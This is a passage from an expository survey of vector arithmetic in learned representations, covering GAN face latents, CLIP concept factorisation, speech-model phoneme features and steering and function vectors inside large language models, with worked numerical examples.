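All these experiments used word2vec or tables of word pairs. A large language model also uses word order, and its hidden state for a word depends on the context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in successive layers. A table of word pairs cannot explain this change, because it gives each word the same counts in every context.

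Karkada and colleagues also found that the geometry predicted by their theory matches that of large language models, and they cite evidence that such models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns. However, they did not alter the language models' training text, so the match does not show that word-pair statistics cause the geometry. A language model might, for example, learn similar directions from the wording of "Paris is the capital of France", whereas a co-occurrence table records only which words are near each other. Chiang and colleagues suggested that future work repeat their experiment with language models that use context.

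## Vector arithmetic in image and speech models

Vector arithmetic also works in some image and speech models, which have no vocabulary to search for the answer. With an image generator, researchers can instead turn the resulting vector into a picture and look at it.

### Turning codes into pictures and pictures into codes

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real training example. As the two train together, the generator's images become harder to tell from real ones.

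Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a GAN called DCGAN, which turns a latent code of 100 numbers into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. The first layer converts the code into a small grid with many values at each position, and four more layers enlarge the grid step by step to the size of the image. They trained one such network on about 350,000 unlabelled faces from the web.

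Unlike a GAN, a variational autoencoder can find the code for an existing photograph. Its encoder turns an image into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a bell-curve distribution, so that the decoder can also generate new images from random codes. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) combined the two designs in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* by using one network as both the decoder and the GAN's generator.

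### Glasses, poses and mustaches

*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the best-known DCGAN example, "man with glasses" − "man without glasses" + "woman without glasses". The generator turns the resulting vector into a picture of a woman with glasses.

Radford and colleagues found that the results were unstable when they used a single face for each of the three terms, but became stable when they averaged the codes of three faces per term. Averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each face, but part of the improvement may come from scale. If A, B and C are independent random codes, each coordinate of A − B + C has three times the variance it has in an ordinary code, so the generator receives an unusual input. Averaging three codes per term divides the variance by three, returning it to that of an ordinary code.

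As a control, Radford and colleagues did the same arithmetic directly on the pixels. This produced a blurred overlap of faces, which were not aligned. They also computed a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding different amounts of this vector to random codes turned other faces by different amounts.

The main weakness of the word-analogy test is that it excludes C from the possible answers. This demonstration avoids that weakness because a result too close to C would show the woman without glasses. But Radford and colleagues chose the examples, judged the pictures by eye and reported no success rate.

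Larsen and colleagues computed directions from many more images. They trained their model on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces, without using its labels for 40 yes/no attributes. They then encoded all the images and computed a vector for each attribute by subtracting the average code of the images without it from the average code of the images with it. Adding the vector for bangs to a face's code gave the face bangs that matched its hair colour and texture.

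The mustache vector also included a male component, because mustaches and being male are correlated in the photographs. This would happen even if every code were a perfect sum of attribute directions. Suppose a set has 500 men and 500 women, and 100 of the men have mustaches. Everyone with a mustache is a man, but only 400 of the 900 people without one are, or 44%. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore the mustache direction plus 0.56 times the direction from female to male. Comparing men with mustaches only to men without them would remove the male component. The DCGAN example makes such a matched comparison, since both faces that define the glasses offset are male.

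In 2017 Ha and Eck reported similar arithmetic for sketches. They subtracted the vector for a pig's head from the vector for a whole pig, added the result to the vector for a cat's head, and got a sketch of a whole cat.

*Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) describes a network that Reed and colleagues built in 2015 as learning both its embeddings and its generator in order to complete analogies from differences between images. The network's success shows that a network can learn such arithmetic when training rewards it. By contrast, neither DCGAN's training objective nor skip-gram's involves analogies.

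### Separating entangled attributes

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) developed a way to change one attribute of a face while holding another fixed. They worked with two later face generators, PGGAN and StyleGAN, and five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.

They generated 500,000 faces from random codes, and a separate classifier scored each face for every attribute. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of them to find a flat boundary in the latent space that separates the two groups. The unit vector **n** perpendicular to this boundary is the attribute's direction. To edit a face with code **z**, they feed **z** + α**n** to the generator, where α sets the strength of the change.

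In PGGAN, each boundary correctly classified over 95% of the faces held back from the two extreme groups. Accuracy was lower on the remaining 480,000 faces, partly because many of them are ambiguous, such as those of middle-aged people, but it was still above 75%. The edits also have a limited range, because moving a code too far from the boundary makes the face stop looking like the same person.

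Directions for different attributes are often not at right angles. In PGGAN, moving a face along the age direction raised its age score by 0.50 but also its gender score by 0.35, so faces became more male as they were made older. The correlations between attributes were very similar in the training photographs, in the generated faces and between the directions themselves. The generator apparently learned the link between age and gender from its training photographs, in which older people were more often men.

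The remedy is a projection. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, Shen and colleagues replace the direction **n₁** with

**n₁** − (**n₁**·**n₂**) **n₂**

For example, let the gender direction be (0, 1) and the age direction (0.8, 0.6). Each step towards old age also moves the code 0.6 towards male. The dot product of the two directions is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0, 1) from the age direction leaves (0.8, 0), which does not move the code along the gender direction. With this correction, faces aged without becoming noticeably more male. The same method can hold several attributes fixed at once.

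Changing one attribute can still change another when their directions are at right angles. StyleGAN converts its random code into a second code, from which it generates the image. In the space of these second codes, almost all the attribute directions are already at right angles, so the projection changes very little. Yet moving a face along the age direction raised its eyeglasses score by 0.20 and its age score by 0.54. In the space of random codes, right angles imply uncorrelated attribute scores if the scores are linear in the code, because the coordinates are independent. This need not hold for the second codes, which have a more complicated distribution.

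These scores are better evidence than pictures judged by eye because they come from 2,000 generated faces per model. But the directions were also derived from a classifier's labels, so its mistakes could affect both the edits and their evaluation.

### Image-text models and sums of concepts

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its caption a high dot product and mismatched pairs a low one. If **u** is the embedding of a caption and **v** is the embedding of an image, the probability of the caption given the image is proportional to exp(**u**·**v**), as in skip-gram's softmax.

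Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether CLIP's caption embeddings are sums of one vector for each concept. This property is called linear factorisation. For "red car" it means

**u**(red car) = **u₀** + **u**(red) + **u**(car)

where **u₀** is the same for all captions in the set. To find the vectors, Trager and colleagues embed every combination of the concepts. The average of all the embeddings is **u₀**, and the average of those that mention red, minus **u₀**, is the vector for red. They proved that these averages give the closest possible approximation by sums. Here is an invented example:

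| Caption | Embedding | Sum of concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| red car | (6, 2) | (6, 1) |
| blue car | (4, 4) | (4, 5) |
| red house | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| blue house | (0, 6) | (0, 5) |

The overall average is (3, 3). The two red captions average (4, 1), so the vector for red is the difference, (1, −2). The same calculation gives (−1, 2) for blue, (2, 0) for car and (−2, 0) for house. Adding a caption's color and object vectors to the overall average gives a point one unit away from the caption's actual vector. The second coordinate of the sum is too low for "red car" and "blue house" and too high for the other two, so the error depends on the product of the two attributes. In the attribute model of word embeddings, the same kind of product kept "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" from forming a parallelogram.

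The exponential turns sums of vectors into products of probabilities, as it did for words. Assuming that the image embeddings span the whole space, Trager and colleagues proved that the factorisation is exact if and only if the concepts are independent under the model's probabilities, given any image. A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most likely colour for an image is the same whatever the object, replacing the embeddings with sums does not change the predicted colour.

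Exact independence would make a model worse at matching captions to some pictures. Suppose an image shows a red car next to a blue house. If caption embeddings were exact sums, "red car" + "blue house" would equal "blue car" + "red house". The two correct captions would then have the same total score as the two wrong ones, so the model could not score both correct captions above both wrong ones.

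Trager and colleagues measured the fit on the labels of two image collections. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, and UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. They repeated the measurement with a randomly initialised text encoder. The last column below divides the error by the typical gap between two captions:

| Captions and encoder | Error of the sums | Gap between two captions | Error ÷ gap |
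|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, trained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| MIT-States, random | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| UT Zappos, trained | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| UT Zappos, random | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The random encoder has smaller errors, but only because its embeddings lie much closer together. Relative to the spread of each encoder's embeddings, the trained encoder fits better, though only modestly for MIT-States. Some of the structure therefore comes from the wording. "A red car" and "a red house" share the word "red", and even an untrained network gives similar inputs similar outputs.

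Captions without shared words make a better test. Trager and colleagues plotted "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", as well as some countries and their capitals. The edges were roughly parallel with the trained encoder but not with the random one. This is evidence that training creates some of the structure, although it rests on a few plots of chosen words. It also doesn't rule out Schluter's objection that lines between two clusters look parallel even if they join the wrong words.

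A concept vector differs from the embedding of the corresponding word. Trager and colleagues compared the two by classifying images with sums of concept vectors and with sums of word embeddings. The next table includes these two methods and a third, "whole captions", which compares each image with a caption for every combination. For MIT-States, that takes 28,175 captions, while the first two methods each need only 360 vectors.

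| Method | MIT-States, both labels correct | UT Zappos, both labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole captions | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Separate captions for attribute and object | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Concept vectors from averaging | 11.5% | 10.8% |

The averaged vectors did better than the separate captions on both collections, and better than the whole captions on MIT-States. So linear factorisation can hold fairly well even where adding the embeddings of actual words works less well.

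Averaging the vectors also removes some meanings that depend on context. Given the prompt "a photo of a green house", the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a greenhouse. When Trager and colleagues replaced the prompt's embedding with the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house", it drew a house painted green, because the vector for "green" was an average over several objects. The sums did not produce good images for more complex settings such as "underwater" and "in a volcano". The fit was also worse for sets of phrases that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder".

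### Moving offsets between text and images

An offset between image embeddings can also be added to a text embedding. Trager and colleagues searched for photographs of a particular garment in a described scene, such as someone wearing a certain shirt on a couch. They embedded the description with the words "a shirt", added the average embedding of five photographs of that shirt, and subtracted the average for shirts in general. This method achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the description alone and 0.28 for an earlier method that trains a new word for each garment.

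The score fell to 0.22 when the average for shirts in general was not subtracted. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different parts of the space, so adding an image embedding to a text embedding also adds whatever distinguishes images from text. Subtracting one image embedding from another cancels that component. Differences between image embeddings then only need to match differences between text embeddings, just as offsets between words do not depend on where the zero point lies.

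The reverse operation adds the offset between two texts to an image and looks for the nearest image. In 2021, Couairon and colleagues introduced SIMAT, a test of how well this works. In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), a CLIP model fine-tuned with its usual objective scored 36.0 on SIMAT. Adding objective terms that bring the image and text embeddings closer together raised the score to between 42.2 and 42.5.

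### Sums and offsets in image embeddings

Images have no shared words, so they avoid one of the problems with captions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) applied the averaging method to image embeddings from CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, which trains on images alone. One of their three main datasets, dSprites, contains images of simple figures that vary in shape, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position.

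Uselis and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between embeddings that the sums explain. In the example with cars and houses, the average squared distance from the overall mean is 10 and the average squared error is 1, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Before measuring R², they kept only the part of the space that linear classifiers use to recognise the concepts, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score.

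The trained models had an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between 0.12 and 0.42. The sums therefore explain about half of the variation in the trained models, and they would explain part of that even without training. Changes in different concepts were also closer to perpendicular in the trained models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for a randomly initialised network. Models with a higher R² tended to recognise unseen combinations of concepts more accurately.

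The datasets for these measurements contain every combination of the concepts, unlike collections of ordinary photographs. Because some pictures show an attribute more clearly than others, a method called GDE weights each image by how well it matches the text for its attribute and object. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes how GDE computes the directions in a flat space tangent to the curved space of embeddings, then recombines them to recognise new attribute-object pairs.

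Demonstrations with a single example remain common. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) computes "group of dogs" − "dog" + "bird", which should give a group of birds. Tests on many analogies between natural photographs are less encouraging. *VASR* (2022) uses analogies such as a man in one picture becoming a monkey in the next. People solved 90% of them, while the models, including those that applied the parallelogram rule to image embeddings, solved fewer than 55%.

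Haim and McNamee tested offsets with far more controls, using puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one small coloured grid into another. They embedded 500 pairs of grids from each of 794 puzzles with DINOv3 and MAE, two networks trained on unlabelled images. They subtracted the embedding of each input grid from that of its output grid, then assigned each offset to the puzzle with the nearest average offset.

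| Vectors | Correct puzzle |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.2% |
| MAE | 86.9% |
| Raw pixels, randomly projected | 43.9% |
| Untrained network | 38.3% |
| Chance | 0.13% |

Raw pixels did hundreds of times better than chance, so much of the regularity is already in the grids, and colour explains some of it. When Haim and McNamee recoloured every pair at random, the trained networks still identified over 75% of the offsets, while none of the controls identified more than about 31%.

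A second experiment compared the average offset from a puzzle's example pairs with the offset of its test pair. The two pointed in similar directions, whereas offsets from different puzzles were nearly at right angles. The example and test offsets agreed just as closely in the untrained network as in the trained ones. The networks differed only when the researchers scrambled the cells of the correct output. The angle between the original and scrambled offsets was 15 to 19 degrees in trained networks, 5 to 7 degrees in untrained ones and at most 5 degrees for pixels. Training therefore made the offsets more sensitive to how the cells are arranged.

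Neither experiment includes the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used for words. If all the inputs of a puzzle look alike and all its outputs look alike, the offsets will be similar even when inputs and outputs are mismatched. Pairing each input with the output of another example from the same puzzle would show how large this effect is.

### Arithmetic on speech sounds

Speech offers a more precise test, because phonologists have already described each sound by a list of features. The sounds [b] and [p] differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do [d] and [t]. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts, represent these relations by the parallelogram rule:

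[b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]

They looked up the features of each sound in the PanPhon database and chose sets of four sounds in which the first two differ in exactly the same way as the last two. This gave 236 sets from English recordings and 468 from a collection of 95 other languages. Together, the sets cover 19 features. The vector for one occurrence of a sound is the average of the model's vectors over its duration.

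Because every recording of [b] has a slightly different vector, there is no single right answer to look up. Choi and colleagues instead computed the average cosine similarity between recordings of [b] and the result of the arithmetic. They counted a success if it was higher than the similarity between [b] and a randomly chosen other sound, but lower than the similarity between two recordings of [b]. The 99% confidence intervals also had to be separate. For comparison, they ran the same test on two standard descriptions of a sound's frequencies, which involve no training:

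| Vectors | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC (untrained) | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram (untrained) | 0% | 0% |

The three speech models were trained only on English, and 68% of the sets from other languages include a sound that does not occur in the English recordings. WavLM still did about as well on these languages as on English.

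These percentages are not comparable with scores on word analogies, because the criterion is more lenient. The result only has to be closer to [b] than a random sound is, and [p] and [d] may already be that close because each shares most of its features with [b]. Choi and colleagues did not include a baseline that uses [p] or [d] alone, which would have been similar to Linzen's nearest-neighbour baselines for words. The untrained MFCC vectors also did much better when the researchers isolated each sound before computing them, reaching 67% in English and 50% in the other languages. However, nearly all the similarities between MFCC vectors are close to 1, so these successes depend on small differences.

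Choi and colleagues also ran Fournier and colleagues' pairing consistency test, which compares offsets from true pairs with those from shuffled pairs. The speech models again scored higher than the frequency descriptions, and their scores usually peaked in the middle layers rather than the last one. This is better evidence for parallel offsets, but only 36 of the English sets and 112 of the others were suitable for the test.

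In a further experiment, the researchers changed the vectors and used software to measure the effect on the sound. They trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's vectors back into sound. To get a voicing vector, they subtracted the average vector of all voiceless consonants from that of all voiced ones, much as Larsen and colleagues did for mustaches. They then multiplied the voicing vector by a random number between −5 and 5 and added it to a single sound in a recording. They repeated this 3,000 times for each of eight features.

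The vectors for all eight features changed the expected acoustic measurement in the expected direction, and larger multiples generally had larger effects. For example, adding more of the voicing vector to [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier. Adding the lip-rounding vector to the vowel [i] lowered its resonant frequencies, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no rounded [i]. The same procedure with MFCC vectors had little or no effect. The results may depend partly on the vocoder, since Choi and colleagues evaluated only one type.

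The speech vectors for nasal and voiced sounds point in similar directions, since nasal sounds are almost always voiced. An offset from a single pair of sounds, such as [b] − [p], typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector computed from all sounds. The shared direction therefore accounts for about a quarter of a typical offset's squared length, much as Arora and colleagues found for words.

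*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses phonological vectors to recognise speech sounds, and represents each sound by the model's vector at its midpoint instead of the average over its duration. The arithmetic is more reliable with midpoint vectors, perhaps because the edges of a sound blend into its neighbours.

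## Vector arithmetic inside large language models

Unlike word2vec, which gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, a large language model computes a new vector each time the word occurs and changes it from layer to layer. The model starts by looking up a fixed embedding for each token. In every layer, attention heads add vectors carrying information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds another vector computed from the result. The hidden state at a given layer is the sum of the starting embedding and all the vectors added so far.

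A hidden state encodes more than meaning, because the model uses it to predict the next token. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives the example of "boat", which means a vehicle that floats but is also a lowercase singular noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The parallelogram rule adds and subtracts all of this information at once. In "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", the meanings might combine correctly while the spelling information combines into something that matches no word.

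### Separating meaning from spelling

Feucht and colleagues removed much of this interference in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They used two kinds of heads they identified in earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens.

Each head has two matrices that determine what it copies. The value matrix V compresses a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the output matrix O expands the result to 4,096 numbers again. Multiplying a hidden state by the product OV therefore extracts the information that the head would copy from it. The method works as follows:

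1. Put the same prefix before every word in a relation, as in "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece", and run each phrase through the model separately.
2. Take the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
3. Add up the OV matrices of the 80 heads that copy meaning most strongly. Feucht and colleagues call this sum the concept lens.
4. Multiply each hidden state by the concept lens.
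5. Apply the parallelogram rule to the results, and find the nearest of all the words in the relation, including the question words.

These invented hidden states show how this can help. The first coordinate separates capitals from countries, the second separates China from Greece, and the third holds spelling:

| Word | Hidden state | Without spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
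| Athens | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0) |
| China | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Beijing | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Athens − Greece + China | (2, 2, 6) | (2, 2) |

With all three coordinates, the result is 5 units from "Beijing" and 2.2 from "Athens". Without the spelling coordinate, it matches "Beijing" exactly.

This kind of arithmetic gave the right word 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time with hidden states multiplied by the concept lens. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting the model with five worked examples.

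Feucht and colleagues also built a token lens in the same way, using the heads that copy exact tokens. It worked better when the answer involved a change of spelling. With this lens, "coding" − "code" + "dance" gives "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs such as "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because verb agreement has little to do with meaning.

The choice of heads mattered. As a control, Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of all the model's heads, and this did worse than the better of the two lenses on all relations except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The lenses consist of the model's own weights, with no fitting to analogies, so training on the test cannot explain the improvement.

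Each lens is a sum of 80 matrices and can pass on all 4,096 dimensions. But accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, so the information these analogies need fits in about a sixteenth of the dimensions.

Without a prefix, accuracy on currencies fell sharply, probably because a word like "real" is not recognisable as a currency on its own, but accuracy on common capitals rose slightly. The method did less well on some relations that look simple, such as "look : looking", and its wrong answers were often words from the question.

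The 80% score cannot be compared directly with word2vec's scores. The candidates came from the word list for one relation instead of a whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier, but they included the question words, which makes it harder. Feucht and colleagues also did not compare true pairs with shuffled ones. The offset has to move the result away from "China", but any general shift from countries to capitals might be enough if "Beijing" is the closest capital to "China".

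### Sequences and sentences as bindings

A hidden state at the end of a sentence has to record who did what to whom. A plain sum of word vectors cannot do this because it ignores word order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang and McCoy, proposes that models instead add bindings, each of which combines a filler, such as a digit or a word, with a role, such as "second place" or "subject".

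Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. For example, binding (1, 2) to (3, 1) gives 3, 1, 6 and 2. The proposed hidden state is the sum of all the bindings, multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a constant vector **t**.

Analogies follow because the shared bindings cancel. Write 2₁ for the vector that the digit 2 contributes in first place, 1₂ for the vector that 1 contributes in second place, and so on. Three sequences then have the hidden states

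⟨2 1 7⟩ = 2₁ + 1₂ + 7₃ + **t**

⟨3 1 0⟩ = 3₁ + 1₂ + 0₃ + **t**

⟨3 5 0⟩ = 3₁ + 5₂ + 0₃ + **t**

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves 5₂ − 1₂, because 3₁, 0₃ and **t** cancel. Adding this offset to the first line replaces 1₂ with 5₂:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = 2₁ + 5₂ + 7₃ + **t** = ⟨2 5 7⟩

Zhang and McCoy tested such analogies on small recurrent networks that they had trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, each from 0 to 19. In each analogy, the answer differed from the starting sequence in one to three of the six places. The correct sequence was the candidate nearest to the result of the arithmetic 99.2% of the time, even though the candidates included the sequences used to pose the analogy. The offsets must therefore be accurate enough to bring the result closer to the answer than to the similar starting sequence.

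This cancellation would work equally well if each combination of digit and place had its own unrelated vector. The binding theory makes the more specific prediction that "7 in second place" and "7 in fifth place" share a filler. To test this, Zhang and McCoy fitted the binding formula to sequences that lacked certain combinations, such as 7 in second place, then used the fitted formula to construct hidden states for sequences that contained them. From these states, the part of the network that generates the output produced the right sequence 94% of the time on average.

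They also tested real language models on sentences of the form "the doctor will help the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The binding formula explained at least 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models designed to embed sentences. For three large language models, it explained between 64% and 74% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89, compared with about 0.3 for inflection in word2vec. But all these sentences follow one template, so two of them can differ in far fewer other ways than two unrelated words can.

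### Transplanting the step from a country to its capital

In these experiments, the researchers did the arithmetic themselves, outside the model. The arithmetic could work on a model's hidden states even if the model never adds such an offset when it answers a question. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes more generally that a direction can be stable but causally irrelevant. To find out whether a model uses a vector, researchers have to change the vector while the model is running and observe the output.

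Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model with 24 layers. They first applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. The prompt gave the capital of Somalia as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The early layers produced nonsense. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

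The feed-forward network in layer 19 made the change by adding a vector **o** to the hidden state. If **o** works like the offset from a country to its capital, it should also turn "China" into "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues recorded **o** from the Polish prompt and ran the model on meaningless text that repeated "table mug free China". This text leads the model to predict "China" but contains no hint about capitals. They replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward networks with **o**, and "Beijing" became the top prediction.

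They repeated the experiment with other countries, and with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense. The table shows how often the right answer became the top prediction and how often the transplant had no real effect:

| Task | Right answer on top | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lower case to capitalised | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

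In many of the remaining cases, the right capital moved up without reaching the top, typically from about tenth place to third. Each vector came from a single prompt, so some failures may reflect a noisy example. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. It answered "Vienna" for Armenia, for example.

The effect depends on the vector's direction and does not come merely from disturbing the model. On a task that required a capitalised colour word, the model scored 41%. Its score fell to 4.5% when Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks from the top third of its layers, and recovered to 29.5% when they added the capitalising vector in place of those networks. When they subtracted the vector instead, the model scored 0%.

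The method transferred only partly to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Capitalisation worked well, but the effects were weaker for capital cities and past tenses. In GPT2-Medium, capitalisation was less reliable when the capitalised word consisted of several tokens, as "Purple" does.

Some relations showed no sign of the mechanism. When several inputs share an answer, as many people share a nationality, the input word did not become the top-ranked word in the middle layers before the answer appeared. The results for plural nouns were also mostly negative, even though each noun has its own plural.

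The model also seems to use this step only to recall facts from training. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16 without "Poland" appearing first. Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM, a much larger model, when they removed 24 of its feed-forward networks. Accuracy on the colour task fell by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, but by 73% when it had to capitalise the word itself.

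### Function vectors

A vector can also represent a whole task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task. They replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (ten heads in GPT-J).

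Adding this vector to a hidden state about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task without any examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples in its prompt.

A function vector differs from the offset between a question word and its answer. The function vector for opposites worked, but an offset that turned both "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot" would have to equal its own negative, so it would be zero. Function vectors also lost much of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that they start a non-linear computation in the layers that follow. The method may not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports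 no success so far in getting Gemma 3 models to perform tasks this way without examples.

### Offsets, probes and steering vectors

Researchers say that a model represents gender linearly when offsets such as "queen" − "king" are parallel, when a linear probe can predict gender from a hidden state, or when adding a steering vector changes the gender of the output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out how these three ideas are related at the model's final layer.

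There the model compares the last hidden state, **h**, with an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of the dot product, as in skip-gram's softmax. The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [ p(queen) / p(king) ] = **h**·(**queen** − **king**)

The offset between two words' output vectors is a probe, because its dot product with the hidden state shows which word the model rates as more likely and by how much. If the offset between "woman" and "man" is parallel to the offsets for other gendered pairs, one direction measures gender for all of them.

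A steering vector **s** has to meet different conditions. Adding **s** to **h** changes the log ratio above by **s**·(**queen** − **king**), which should be positive. It should not also change the odds of the French translation "roi" relative to "king", so **s**·(**roi** − **king**) should be zero. The gender offset meets both conditions only if it is at right angles to the language offset.

Training does not determine whether it is. Suppose we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and every hidden state by the transpose of the inverse matrix. All the dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between the output vectors can change. Here is an invented example with two versions of the same model:

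| Vector | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden state | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |

The hidden state's dot products with the four words are −5, −1, 1 and 5 in both versions. In version 1, the gender offset is (2, 0) and the language offset is (0, 2), so their cosine is zero. In version 2, the offsets are (2, 0) and (2, 2), and their cosine is 0.71. Someone who looked only at version 2 might conclude that the model fails to separate being female from being French, although the two versions behave identically.

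The parallelogram is preserved, since "queen" − "king" + "roi" equals "reine" in both versions. Yao and colleagues therefore criticise the common practice of using cosines to support the claim that offsets are constant, because cosines depend on a measure of angle and the claim does not.

Park and colleagues propose a replacement for the ordinary dot product between output vectors. It should make two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not independent in this sense, because one word cannot undergo both changes. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept reveals little about its value for an independent one. This leads them to the causal inner product:

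⟨**x**, **y**⟩ = **x**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **y**

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which describes how much they spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. In version 2, Σ⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying it by the language offset (2, 2) gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender offset (2, 0) is zero. The causal inner product therefore recovers the right angle between the two offsets, which ordinary cosine does not.

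Multiplying a probe by the same matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives a steering vector. For the gender offset (2, 0), this vector is (2, −2). Adding it to the hidden state raises the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by 4 without changing the log ratio of "roi" to "king". Adding the offset itself would raise both log ratios by 4.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, most of them from BATS. For 26 concepts, a word pair's offset aligned more closely with the average offset of the other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Differences between random words are a weaker control than the shuffled pairs Fournier and colleagues used.

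In their example, the model's top prediction after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a small amount of the gender vector changed it to "Queen", and adding more changed it to "queen". At the highest setting, "king" was no longer among the top five words.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this may be only weak evidence that it is the right inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and a later paper by the same group, argues that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

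The theory also has a narrow scope. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, the method handles only binary concepts that pairs of single-token words can express. It also does not cover the middle layers, where Feucht et al., Merullo et al. and Todd et al. found their vectors.

The same group has since argued that no flat geometry can be sufficient. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) show that adding a probe's vector directly to a hidden state can raise the probability of unrelated words on the way to the target. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains", and the word "to" temporarily gained much of the probability.

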